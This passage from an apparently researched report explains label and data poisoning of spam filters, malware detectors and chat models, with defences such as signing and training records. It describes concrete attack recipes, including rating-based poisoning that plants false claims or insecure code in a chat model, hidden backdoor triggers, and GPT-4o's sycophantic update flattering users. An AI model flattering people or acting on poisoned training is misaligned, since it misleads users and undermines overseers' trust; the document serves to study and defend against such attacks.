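So few messages can do this because of how SpamBayes scores words. Suppose the word "turbine" appears in 10 of an engineering firm's 5,000 wanted emails and in none of its 5,000 spam emails. Before smoothing, its score is 0, and it rises to 0.91 after the filter trains on 101 dictionary messages as spam. The score of a common word that appears in 1,000 emails of each kind rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. The attack therefore does most harm to the scores of specialised words, which previously helped the filter recognise messages about the firm's business.

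Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the 1% figure understates the attack's size. When the attack messages made up 2% of the mail, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together, and the dictionary version contained 7 times as many, so more than 85% of the text in the training data came from the attacker. A provider could check for such large messages. The researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this.

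### One chosen email

A company bidding for a contract might try to keep a rival's bid from reaching the client by sending the client spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues called this a focused attack. The messages can be short because they don't need to affect any other mail.

The experiment used a filter trained on 5,000 emails, with 20 randomly chosen wanted emails as targets, and varied how many of the words in each target the attacker could guess. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 messages and half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because 20 targets is a small sample.

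The attacker needs to guess only some of the words in the target email, because the spam scores of the words he guesses rise a lot, while those of the words he misses fall only slightly. This focused attack is also harder to detect than a dictionary attack. One defence the researchers tried caught every dictionary attack message but could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because they harm an email that hasn't arrived yet.

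### Hiding a voter's password

*Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) applied the same idea to elections. The target was Helios, an online voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research has used to elect its board. Helios can email each voter a login and password, and a voter who never receives them can't vote. The system does nothing when someone doesn't vote. An attacker who knew which voters favoured the other candidate could change the result by getting their invitations treated as spam.

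The researchers trained Bogofilter, an open-source filter that learns much like SpamBayes, on 11,000 of the Enron emails. They then wrote 50 attack emails by alternating words from Helios's templates with typical spam vocabulary. Each was 115 words long, about the length of a real Helios message, and one had the subject line "Lower monthly payment passwords". After training the filter on each attack email, they tested it on 12 genuine Helios messages from four fictional elections.

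The genuine messages' spam scores rose sharply after only a few attack emails, and 50 could push them over Bogofilter's 99% spam threshold. The attack's strength depended on how much training data the filter had, but fewer than 50 emails were sometimes enough even with the full Enron collection.

Jonker and colleagues fed the emails straight into one filter and assumed that the victim would mark every attack email as spam, whereas many people would just delete them. Bogofilter has an optional setting that trains the filter on its own classifications, so the victim wouldn't have to mark the emails. The attack would affect an election only if voters also failed to notice that their invitation was missing and officials didn't remind them to check their spam folders.

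If voters use a large webmail service, an attacker might not need to send them anything. He could open an account there, send the attack emails to himself and report them as spam. All his reports would be correct, so a provider looking for false labels would find none. Nobody has shown that this would work. The researchers did not try it on Gmail because real voters might have lost their invitations and there would have been no reliable way to undo the damage. Helios emails are rare, so the attacker's reports would have few correct labels on similar messages to outweigh, but a provider can easily limit the influence of one mailbox.

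### Imitating a company's headers

Kaspersky researchers attacked their own neural network, DeepQuarantine, by exploiting the fact that its training labels depend on parts of a message that the network doesn't use. According to Securelist, the network uses only technical headers, including their order, the message's identification code and the name of the program that sent it. Its training labels come automatically from the verdicts of Kaspersky's wider anti-spam system, which also examines the rest of the message.

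An attacker can get a rival company's mail treated as spam by sending a message with an obvious phishing link and headers that imitate the rival's. The wider system labels the message as spam because of the link, but DeepQuarantine uses only the headers, so it learns to associate them with spam.

The attack required 5% of the training data, which would be 5 million emails in a set of 100 million, and Securelist thought that monitoring systems would probably notice that many. The researchers then added a hidden trigger by putting a timestamp matching the new model's release date in each identification code, so that the network would classify the company's mail as suspicious on that day. This required only 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 emails in the same example. In another test, they set the timestamp a year ahead, and the checks before release did not detect the attack.

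When the false examples made up 1% of the data, the network relied mostly on the trigger's timestamp and also quarantined more mail from other companies whose identification codes began with a timestamp. Those companies' complaints might expose the attack.

Securelist warned that a poisoned network could cut off contact between the victim and Kaspersky's customers. But DeepQuarantine holds suspicious messages only until Kaspersky has updated its other filters, which then rescan them and deliver the ones that pass. If those filters still work properly, the victim's mail would arrive late, and a bid could miss its deadline.

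### Reports as a weapon

An attacker who files false spam reports doesn't have to guess which words the victim's mail will contain, but he needs accounts that receive that mail. If the mail is a public newsletter, he can subscribe the accounts to it.

Bursztein's main example of feedback weaponization was the 2017 4chan campaign against CNN's app, which used thousands of one-star ratings to lower the app's ranking in Google's and Apple's stores. He did not say whether the ratings trained a classifier, but the campaign shows that a crowd of volunteers can replace purchased accounts.

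Bursztein also reproduced a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He listed revenge and covering one's tracks as other motives. He gave no prices, sales figures or examples from Gmail, so the post is evidence that people discussed the trade, but not of how large it was.

He also described a more devious version, in which some attackers give fake likes to an innocent person's content in the hope that Google will blame and penalise the owner. A spammer could do the same to a rival by having 1,000 obviously fake accounts mark the rival's newsletter as *not* spam, so that the rival appears to be manipulating the votes.

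### What the complaint limits change

Large mail services, including Google and Yahoo, now publish a limit on spam reports and tell senders to stay below 0.3%. The limit is low because honest recipients rarely complain, so an attacker needs only a few accounts to push a sender over it.

Google treats anyone who sends about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours as a bulk sender, and the status is permanent. Suppose a shop sends its newsletter to 5,000 Gmail users and none complains. An attacker who subscribes 16 Gmail accounts and reports the newsletter from each one raises the complaint rate to 16 in 5,016, or 0.32%. At Hearn's 2014 price, the accounts would cost $1.60.

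| Honest Gmail recipients | Honest spam reports | False reports needed to reach 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 201 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,007 |

Reaching 0.3% hurts delivery but doesn't block the newsletter outright. A bulk sender above the limit also becomes ineligible for mitigation, Google's help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. An attacker could therefore keep a daily newsletter ineligible with one burst of false reports a week. According to Yahoo's *FAQs*, the company evaluates mail continuously and may delay messages from domains with many complaints, but it doesn't usually send mail to the spam folder because of a poor reputation alone.

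Google's Postmaster Tools calculates the spam rate only from mail that has a valid DKIM signature, a cryptographic mark of the sending domain, and that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients. The table instead assumes that Google counts every recipient and every report. Google does not define "engaged", but the term may exclude accounts that never open their mail. The restriction could also help the attacker. If only 2,000 of the shop's subscribers are engaged, he needs only seven reports, provided that his own accounts count as engaged.

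Google also doesn't say whether the rate it shows senders is the one its filter uses. It could include every report in the displayed rate but ignore suspicious ones when filtering mail. Bursztein advised against letting user feedback directly trigger penalties, and recommended checking that reports are authentic and combining them with other evidence. If Gmail follows that advice, reports from 16 new accounts may have very little effect.

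### Getting honest people to complain

An attacker can avoid using fake accounts by getting real people to report a shop's newsletter as spam. He might enter thousands of strangers' addresses in the shop's sign-up form, and some of those people will report the newsletter because they never asked for it. According to SAP (2022), mailbox providers hold the sender partly responsible because it failed to protect its form. A shop can prevent this by requiring new subscribers to confirm by email.

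Twilio's guidance on abuse describes the DKIM replay attack, in which an attacker resends a genuine signed email to new recipients. The signature remains valid, so the message seems to come from the original sender, whose reputation suffers when people complain. Google's spam rate counts only mail with a valid signature, which excludes ordinary forgeries but wouldn't exclude these copies.

In both cases, the people who complain are telling the truth, since they received mail they hadn't asked for. A provider that looks only for dishonest reporters would miss the attack.

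### Political mail in 2025 and 2026

No public source from 2025 or 2026 appears to confirm an organised campaign of false spam reports against a legitimate sender's email. The closest case is a dispute over American political fundraising.

In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned Google that Gmail's filtering might be unlawfully partisan. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the filter considers whether people mark an email as spam, and whether an advertising agency sends a lot of mail that people often mark as spam. If so, false reports against one client of an agency might also cause its other clients' mail to be treated as spam.

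Specialists blamed the senders' own mailing habits. Krebs on Security (2025) interviewed people at two companies that run spamtraps, addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Both said that WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, sent mail to their traps far more often than ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. This would explain a poor sender reputation even if nobody had filed false reports.

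One reader commenting on the article wondered whether a group could sign up for mail from a campaign they disliked and report it all as spam. Another promised to flag every message from any Republican organisation. If thousands of people did that independently, the filter would receive much the same labels as in an attack, but only the labels from people who had asked for the mail would be false.

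The limits now matter more to political senders. Google's new programme for US political committees was due to start on 8 September 2026 and applies the 0.3% limit to each member's 14-day average, according to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026). Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail’s Spam Filters* (2026) reports that a committee above the limit violates the policy. Although that article's title says campaigns will bypass the filters, Cocito's *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (2026) tells them that membership neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox.

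The longer period means a sudden attack needs more accounts. Suppose a committee emails 100,000 Gmail users every day and 0.1% of them report each message as spam. If Google averages the daily rates, an opponent could reach the limit with about 200 accounts that each report every message for two weeks, or with about 2,900 that report on a single day. The 200 accounts would be enough only if the committee's mail kept reaching their inboxes after they reported it.

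### What each attack needs and who notices

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting his own spam as not spam | Accounts and a sending machine | Recipients, as soon as the spam reaches their inboxes |
| Reporting a rival's mail as spam | Accounts on the rival's mailing list | The rival, when its spam rate rises |
| Dictionary attack | The ability to send mail that the filter trains on | Most users, once ordinary mail goes missing |
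| Focused attack | The same, plus a guess at the victim's words | Perhaps nobody until someone asks about the missing message |

Honest users correct false negatives much faster than false positives, because they read their inboxes but rarely check their spam folders. For this reason, Jonker and colleagues considered false positives the worse error.

A shop whose newsletter is under attack may notice before its subscribers do. Google usually updates the spam rate it shows to senders within 24 hours, although it may leave out days when the sender's volume is low. Yahoo sends participating senders a copy of each message that a user reports, so the shop could see whether many of the complaints came from people who subscribed in the same week. Yahoo also advises senders to remove anyone who complains, so the attacker might get only one report from each false account before having to sign up another.

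Content poisoning gives the victim no such warning, because nobody has reported the victim's mail. In the contract example, the client doesn't know a bid is missing, and the rival assumes it arrived. They may find out only after the client has chosen someone else.

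## False labels in malware detection and chat models

Mail services get many of their labels from the people who read the mail. Companies that build malware detectors often get theirs from other companies' antivirus programs, and companies that build chat models get some from users who rate the models' answers. An attacker can corrupt either kind of label. He can submit false ratings to a chat service directly, but to corrupt a malware detector's labels he first has to fool an antivirus program.

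### How one wrong verdict spreads

VirusTotal is an online service that checks a file with more than 70 antivirus engines and lists each engine's verdict. Anyone can submit a file, and subscribers can get the files and verdicts in bulk. Researchers and security companies use these verdicts as training labels, because nobody can inspect millions of files by hand. EMBER, a public dataset for training malware detectors, got its labels from VirusTotal.

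The engines often disagree, so a dataset builder needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. In fifty of them, the researchers counted a file as malware if even one engine flagged it, so one engine's mistake could give a harmless file a false label. In 104 of the papers, the researchers looked up the verdicts only once, although engines often revise them.

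A stricter rule helps only if the engines make their mistakes independently. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year and found groups of engines with strongly correlated verdicts. According to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), they also identified engines that changed their verdicts to match other vendors', and concluded that this copying was widespread. If a dataset builder requires five engines to agree, and four of the vendors have copied the fifth, a single mistake by the fifth is enough to mislabel a file.

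### Known attacks through VirusTotal

In March 2013 someone used this sharing against Microsoft. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes how the company's automated systems took in hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus programs search for. A day later, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malware. Microsoft corrected the mistakes within eight hours, but they had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

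The slides for the talk, Batchelder and Jia's *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), put the number at about 300 and report that the attacker sent the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. Many vendors passed the files on to one another and wrote detections for them. Microsoft's system classified them as disguised malware and automatically generated a detection pattern from a section of ordinary code, so the pattern also matched legitimate software. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began in late April. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products.

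This was a real attack on shared judgements, and it did harm through automatically written detection patterns. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how many false labels it takes to mislead a trained classifier. Microsoft afterwards stopped its automation from giving "credit" for detections and wanted companies that shared samples to attest where the samples came from.

A better-known case is "VirusTotal Poisoning" in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74% and 98% the same. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had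 made the samples from one original file with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants didn't run, but vendors still classified them as members of the family.

The case fits content poisoning better than label poisoning, because the attacker chose the files and left the labelling to the vendors. It also isn't clear that the labels were false. A broken copy of ransomware can't lock anyone's files, but an analyst could reasonably label it as part of the family it came from. MITRE's entry states that the variants poisoned the data used to train detectors. The entry is good evidence that someone added strange files to a shared collection, but it gives no error rates from before and after, so it is weak evidence that any detector got worse.

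### Making an antivirus engine supply the false label

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) has since shown in the laboratory how an attacker could get clearly false labels out of the same system. The researchers took harmless Android apps and hid a tiny, well-known malicious file in each. One was a 92-byte web page that 46 of 62 engines recognised. The hidden file never does anything, but an average of 20 engines flagged each altered app as malware.

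The researchers put the file in a folder that common machine-learning detectors ignore. The detector's input from the app is the same as before, but the app's label is now "malware". The attacker has in effect flipped the label without setting it directly. Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine had a similar weakness, because its labels came from a system that examined parts of a message that weren't in the network's input.

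In a dataset of 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the detectors' performance by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Poisoning just 0.015% was enough to get one chosen app blocked. The researchers did this by making altered clones of the app, as few as five in some tests, and getting the engines to flag them.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the attack both to get malware accepted and to get harmless programs blocked. To get malware accepted, they first find the few bytes an antivirus engine relies on. They overwrite the second half of the file and scan it again. If the engine no longer flags the file, an important byte was in that half. If it still does, they search the first half. They repeat this until one byte is left, which takes about 20 scans for a file of a million bytes. Once they have overwritten enough of these bytes,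 the engine labels the file harmless, although the file is almost identical to the original for a learning detector. A detector that trains on several such files then accepts the original malware. To get a harmless program blocked, they insert telltale bytes from malware.

The researchers tested the attack with 13 engines, eight detectors and 60 target files, half of them malware. On average, the detectors misjudged 92% of the targets. The poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data per target, which would be 3.6% for an attack on all 60 at once. On the real VirusTotal, the inserted bytes pushed harmless programs past the thresholds that dataset builders commonly use. Altered malware drew far fewer detections there than the original files, but the researchers called this only a potential risk.

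Neither study shows that a commercial antivirus product would learn the false labels. Lan and colleagues said they did not assume that vendors retrain their main engines on files from VirusTotal.

### From a rating to a changed chat model

A chat service can ask a user which of two answers is better, or let the user give a single answer a thumbs up or down. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company first uses such judgements to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. The reward model learns scores r that predict people's choices:

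P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 90 prefer A. The best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by ln(90/10), or 2.20. If an attacker reverses 20 of the 90 votes for A, the gap falls to ln(70/30), or 0.85, and if he reverses 40, it falls to zero.

The company then trains the chat model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

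new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 1 and the model used to answer only A or B, equally often, it now gives A 90% of the time. With the 20 reversed votes, it gives A only 70% of the time.

An attacker can limit the damage to one topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses only the comparisons on a chosen topic, so that the reward model learns wrong scores for that topic.

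Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the chat model on comparisons, and a related method called KTO trains it on single ratings such as a thumbs up.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

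The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI released the update partly because the few users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

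As far as anyone knows, the users' ratings were sincere and nobody had poisoned the labels. The episode still shows that ordinary ratings are used to train a widely used model and can help change how it responds to everyone. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it offered only an "early assessment". In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

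### Planting a claim through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could deliberately change a model for all users. Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but he can't write the answers, so he has to get the model to produce the false claim before he can reward it. For example, he tells the model to flip a coin and reply either that the "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. He gives the first reply a thumbs up and the second a thumbs down. An even chance works well because the model makes the false claim often enough for him to reward it, but not so often that the reward teaches it little.

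The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker had rated 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Before training, the model chose the false claim about wags in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%.

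False financial news was easier to plant, partly because the model chose it 34% of the time without poisoning. Poisoning raised that to about 81%. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary ratings, a hundred for each false one, the figure was still 73%.

Open questions, which are closer to how people use a chat model, gave much weaker results. In most tests the model went back to its original answers about wags and the markets. Even when half of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, it repeated the false content only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. After 200 false ratings, the model switched off a check that protects internet connections in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen an ability a model already has than to teach it a new fact.

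These results come from training with KTO. With DPO, the model gave the false claim in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open ones. These rates are far lower than with KTO, although the researchers called the effects comparable.

They also assumed that the provider trains on unfiltered ratings, and they built the rating logs themselves instead of attacking a live service. They tried the coin prompt on GPT-5, a large commercial model, which gave the planted sentence 43% of the time. That shows the prompt works on a stronger model, but nobody retrained GPT-5 on the ratings.

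The evidence for chat models consists of an accident and a demonstration. OpenAI named no attacker in its account of the GPT-4o update. Hillel and colleagues warned major providers about the method but reported no real campaign of false ratings. Attackers may still have tried one, because outsiders can't see the ratings, just as they can't see Gmail's spam reports.

### How many false preferences it takes

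Ruining a reward model altogether takes many false labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on a public set of comparisons, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. Halving the average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers took false labels on 16.3% of the comparisons for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger.

The damage depends heavily on which labels are swapped. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels on pairs with the closest scores, the reward signal almost vanished. Swapping the 30% with the clearest difference left most of it intact. This is the opposite of the result for support vector machines, where reversing the most obvious labels did more harm than reversing borderline ones. Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. This is a problem for providers because honest raters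 also disagree about those pairs.

It is less clear whether an attacker needs more false labels as the amount of honest data grows. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite earlier theoretical work in which an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. They also derived a minimum for an attacker who reverses existing labels, using a simplified model trained with DPO:

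number of flips ≥ G / 2β

G measures how strongly the honest comparisons together pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a DPO setting that limits how much of this pull one flip can cancel. If G is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips, and possibly many more.

The formula suggests why both findings can be true. Honest comparisons that contradict the attacker increase G, so changing a model's behaviour on a popular subject should get harder as data accumulates. But a million comparisons about recipes and grammar would do little to counter false labels about whether wags exist. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. The same was true of the watch seller's brand name in SpamBayes, where only the correct labels on similar messages counted against him.

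An attacker who knows the reward model can also reduce the number of labels they need to flip. Kusaka and colleagues showed that different sets of flips can produce exactly the same reward model scores, especially when the model uses few features compared with the number of comparisons. Their program takes any planned attack and looks for one that has the same effect with fewer flips. It needs the full set of labels and the model's features, which a paid annotator might conceivably obtain but an ordinary user of a chat service would not.

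*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) describes a defence that discards the comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage, without trying to identify which ones an attacker has reversed. The provider has to guess the largest number of labels that might be false, and it loses honest comparisons along with any false ones.

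## Why false labels are harder to notice than a changed model

Label poisoning is usually harder to notice than model tampering. An intruder who alters a stored spam filter leaves it different from the copy the provider approved, but a spammer who files false reports gets the provider to make the change during routine retraining. There are exceptions, including one in which no practical test can find the change to a tampered model.

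### What each attack leaves behind

Suppose the watch seller bribes an engineer to edit the stored filter so that it accepts his brand name. The provider can catch this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so the provider only has to record the hash when it approves the filter and check that it still matches before each use.

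The engineer might replace the recorded hash too. A digital signature guards against this, because only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to sign a large model made up of many files. The developer hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. Users check the signature, compute the hashes again and reject the model if any differ. The group advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and release.

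More companies now sign the models they publish. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A month later, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free signing library, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google does not appear to have said whether it signs Gmail's filter.

The bribed engineer also needs permission to change the file. Companies usually restrict this permission and log its use, so an investigator would start with a short list of suspects.

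The watch seller, by contrast, uses accounts to press a button that any user may press. The provider's software collects the labels and trains the filter on them, and the provider then approves and signs the result. The hash matches because the provider approved the poisoned filter. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, which depend on its training and data.

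| Check | Filter altered by an intruder | Filter trained on false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the hash with the recorded one | Different | Same |
| Check the signature | Invalid, unless the intruder can sign | Valid |
| Read the log of changes | An unexplained change | A normal release |
| Retrain from the saved data | A different filter | Much the same poisoned filter |
| Study who reported what | Nothing unusual | Perhaps many accounts acting together |

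Hashes work less well for a table of reputation scores, because every batch of feedback changes the table and its hash. If the engineer raised the watch seller's score from 5 to 95 in the live table, the provider could catch him only by checking that each score change followed from the feedback.

### Records of the training data

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check the training process itself. A program records fingerprints of the data used in each training step and of the model before and after it. The program then repeats a random sample of the steps to see whether they give the recorded results. If it repeats 1% of the steps, a trainer who falsifies 300 of them has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of avoiding every check. The method made training a language model with two billion parameters take at most 19% longer. It also lets outsiders check whether a particular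 example was in the training data.

In the watch seller's campaign, such a record could prove that 400 copies of his advertisement entered the training data labeled "not spam", but not that the labels were wrong.

*Poisoned Acoustics*, the study in which 48 false labels made a system mistake trucks for cars, proposes signing the dataset. A program hashes each recording together with its label, then combines the hashes until one is left. If anyone changes a label afterwards, the final hash changes and training stops. In *Position*, Meiklejohn et al. (2025) similarly propose that publishers of open models use signing tools to prove facts about their datasets.

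The attacker in *Poisoned Acoustics* works inside the training process and changes correct labels, so a signed dataset would stop him. Neither a signed dataset nor the signed feedback that OWASP recommends would stop the watch seller, whose labels are already false when they reach the provider.

### Honest users disagree

The provider therefore has to judge the reports themselves, and an honest report may contradict other people's. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, studied newsletters, advertisements and other messages that could reasonably count as either spam or wanted mail. They cited an estimate that two thirds of users want unsolicited commercial email from companies they have dealt with, while a third consider it spam. Some companies also keep sending mail to customers who have unsubscribed.

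According to Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2014), in *Shades of Gray*, Hotmail estimated in 2012 that gray mail caused 75% of all spam complaints. They also pointed out that there is no reliable way to check whether a recipient asked for a message.

Yih and colleagues looked for gray mail in users' disagreements, counting a campaign as gray if it had more than ten messages and between 20% and 80% of its labels were "spam". Their labels came from a daily poll of Hotmail volunteers, but an attacker could exploit the rule if a provider applied it to ordinary reports. If 100 honest users report the watch advertisement as spam and the watch seller adds 26 false not-spam reports, the share of spam labels falls from 100% to 79%, and the advertisement counts as gray mail, a matter of taste.

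Honest people occasionally approve even blatant spam, so a single vote for a scam is weak evidence of bad faith. Isacenkova and Balzarotti examined six months of company email in which users could approve messages that the filter had quarantined. In the scam campaigns that users acted on, they approved an average of 2.25 messages per campaign.

False spam reports against a rival's newsletter are easier to mistake for honest disagreement than the watch seller's votes are, since honest users rarely mark an advertisement for counterfeit watches as legitimate.

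### A filter is supposed to change

A provider can compare each new filter with the previous one, as Bursztein recommends. If someone has tampered with a stored copy, any difference from the original is suspicious. But a retrained filter should differ from the previous one because spam has changed since the last round, so a difference alone is not suspicious.

Suppose the new filter accepts mail from a domain that the old one blocked. The domain may have a new owner, a careless shop may have cleaned up its mailing list, or a spammer may have reported his own mail as legitimate. In each case, the provider sees reports about the domain become more favourable in much the same way.

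In a slow campaign, the harm may also appear long after the first false reports. When users start to complain, the provider has to search through weeks of reports and several versions of the filter. The provider can undo direct tampering with the model by loading the signed copy, but after label poisoning, recent signed copies may be poisoned too.

Like label poisoning, changing a model directly can cause harm after a delay, because an intruder can make the model misbehave only on a certain date or in response to a certain message. But the model file differs from the approved copy as soon as the intruder changes it, so a hash check can find the problem before the harm begins.

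### When the test labels are false too

Providers normally test a new filter on labelled messages they have kept out of training. If the test labels come from the same users as the training labels, the attacker can corrupt both.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 spam messages, and 800 of them are falsely labeled as not spam. A filter that lets all 1,000 through matches 800 of the labels and scores 80%, while a filter that correctly blocks them all scores only 20%.

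More generally, let c be the share of false labels and b the share of the spam that the filter blocks. If it blocks falsely and correctly labelled spam at the same rate, its score is:

score = b(1 − c) + (1 − b)c

When c is 10%, a perfect filter scores 90% and a useless one 10%, so the test still ranks them correctly. When c is 50%, every filter scores 50%. Above 50%, a filter's score falls with each additional spam message it blocks.

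The effect is less obvious when the 1,000 messages are part of a larger test. Suppose the test also includes 99,000 correctly labeled messages, and both filters classify all of them correctly. The filter that lets the spam through now scores 99.8%, and the better filter scores 99.2%. A provider that chose by score would release the worse filter and think it had made a small improvement.

Correct labels would fix the ranking, but a single overall score could still hide the problem, as it did with the mislabelled trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics*. Separate error rates for each category would reveal the attack on trucks, but a mail provider would have to know which advertisement to measure separately.

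Even without an attacker, people mislabel enough email to make a filter's test results unreliable. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite studies in which people misclassified 3–7% of email. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, a filter that misjudges only 0.5% of messages appears to have an error rate of 6.5% when all its mistakes fall on correctly labelled messages. When they all fall on wrongly labelled ones, they match the labels, and the error rate appears to be 5.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% can appear to have anything from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter may appear more accurate.

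The researchers also compared two labels from web volunteers for each of 80,476 emails. The labels disagreed on 8,113, about 10%. More accurate labels require someone to read the mail carefully, which is expensive and raises privacy problems. Cormack and Kołcz concluded that the truth about spam "may be approximated but never realized".

A reference set with independently checked labels can expose the watch seller only if it contains mail similar to his.

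### A sudden change without an attack

On Saturday, 24 January 2026, Gmail users began to see misclassified mail and extra spam warnings. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) gives an ordinary technical cause, though someone who knew about the earlier attempts to skew the filter might have suspected another attempt.

A component that analyses incoming messages failed briefly. Other parts of the system kept resending their requests to it, which overloaded the spam checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail put a warning on messages it hadn't scanned. It also failed to sort some promotional and social mail, and some messages arrived up to ten minutes late. Google's engineers added capacity, temporarily switched off some functions and limited the repeated requests.

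Bursztein recommended watching for a drop in detected attacks or a spike in user reports, but both could also appear during a fault like this one. If spam checks fail, the filter catches less spam, and users probably send more honest reports about what gets through. Google did not publish either figure for that day.

Google's monitoring system alerted engineers ten minutes after the fault began, and they found a high rate of failed operations and long delays. A poisoned filter would produce neither, because the software runs normally but misclassifies some messages.

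### When volume gives the attacker away

Google has counted at least four attempts on Gmail, so false labels can be conspicuous. Each report records the account, the message and the time, so a large campaign gives the provider a lot of evidence. Ramachandran and colleagues used such records to find 1.1 million suspicious accounts.

The watch seller can avoid attention only by filing fewer reports at a time, while the bribed engineer can make one change of any size. If the provider has no recorded hash of the model and doesn't read its logs, that change may be harder to find than 100,000 false reports.

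### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The most serious counterexample is theoretical. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied what can happen when a customer pays a dishonest trainer to build a classifier. The trainer adds a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer. In their example, a bank buys a program that decides on loans, and the trainer secretly sells applicants a way to get approved through tiny changes to their applications, such as altering the last few digits of the amount requested.

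One version of the backdoor works with any classifier. The trainer adds a routine that changes the answer if one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. Only the trainer has the secret key needed to make such a signature, so the bank could test the program for years without finding an input that triggers the routine. But someone who read the code might recognise it, because the researchers made no effort to hide it.

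Another version stays hidden even from someone who can see the training data and every number in the model. It applies to a simple kind of network that passes its input through many randomly chosen cosine waves, then adds up the results with weights learned in training. The sign of the total decides the answer. The dishonest trainer draws numbers for the waves that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to any input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since

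cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

each wave changes sign, so the total does too, and the answer is reversed.

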